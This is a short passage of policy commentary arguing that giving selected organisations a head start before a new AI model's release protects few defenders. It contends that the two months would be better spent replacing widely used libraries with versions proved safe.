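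Anthropic or its competitors would have to repeat the exercise with each new model, and whoever runs it has to choose which organisations go first. A hospital or small business outside the chosen group gets little protection for software that only it uses. The two months would do more lasting good if defenders could spend part of that time replacing widely used libraries with versions proved safe.
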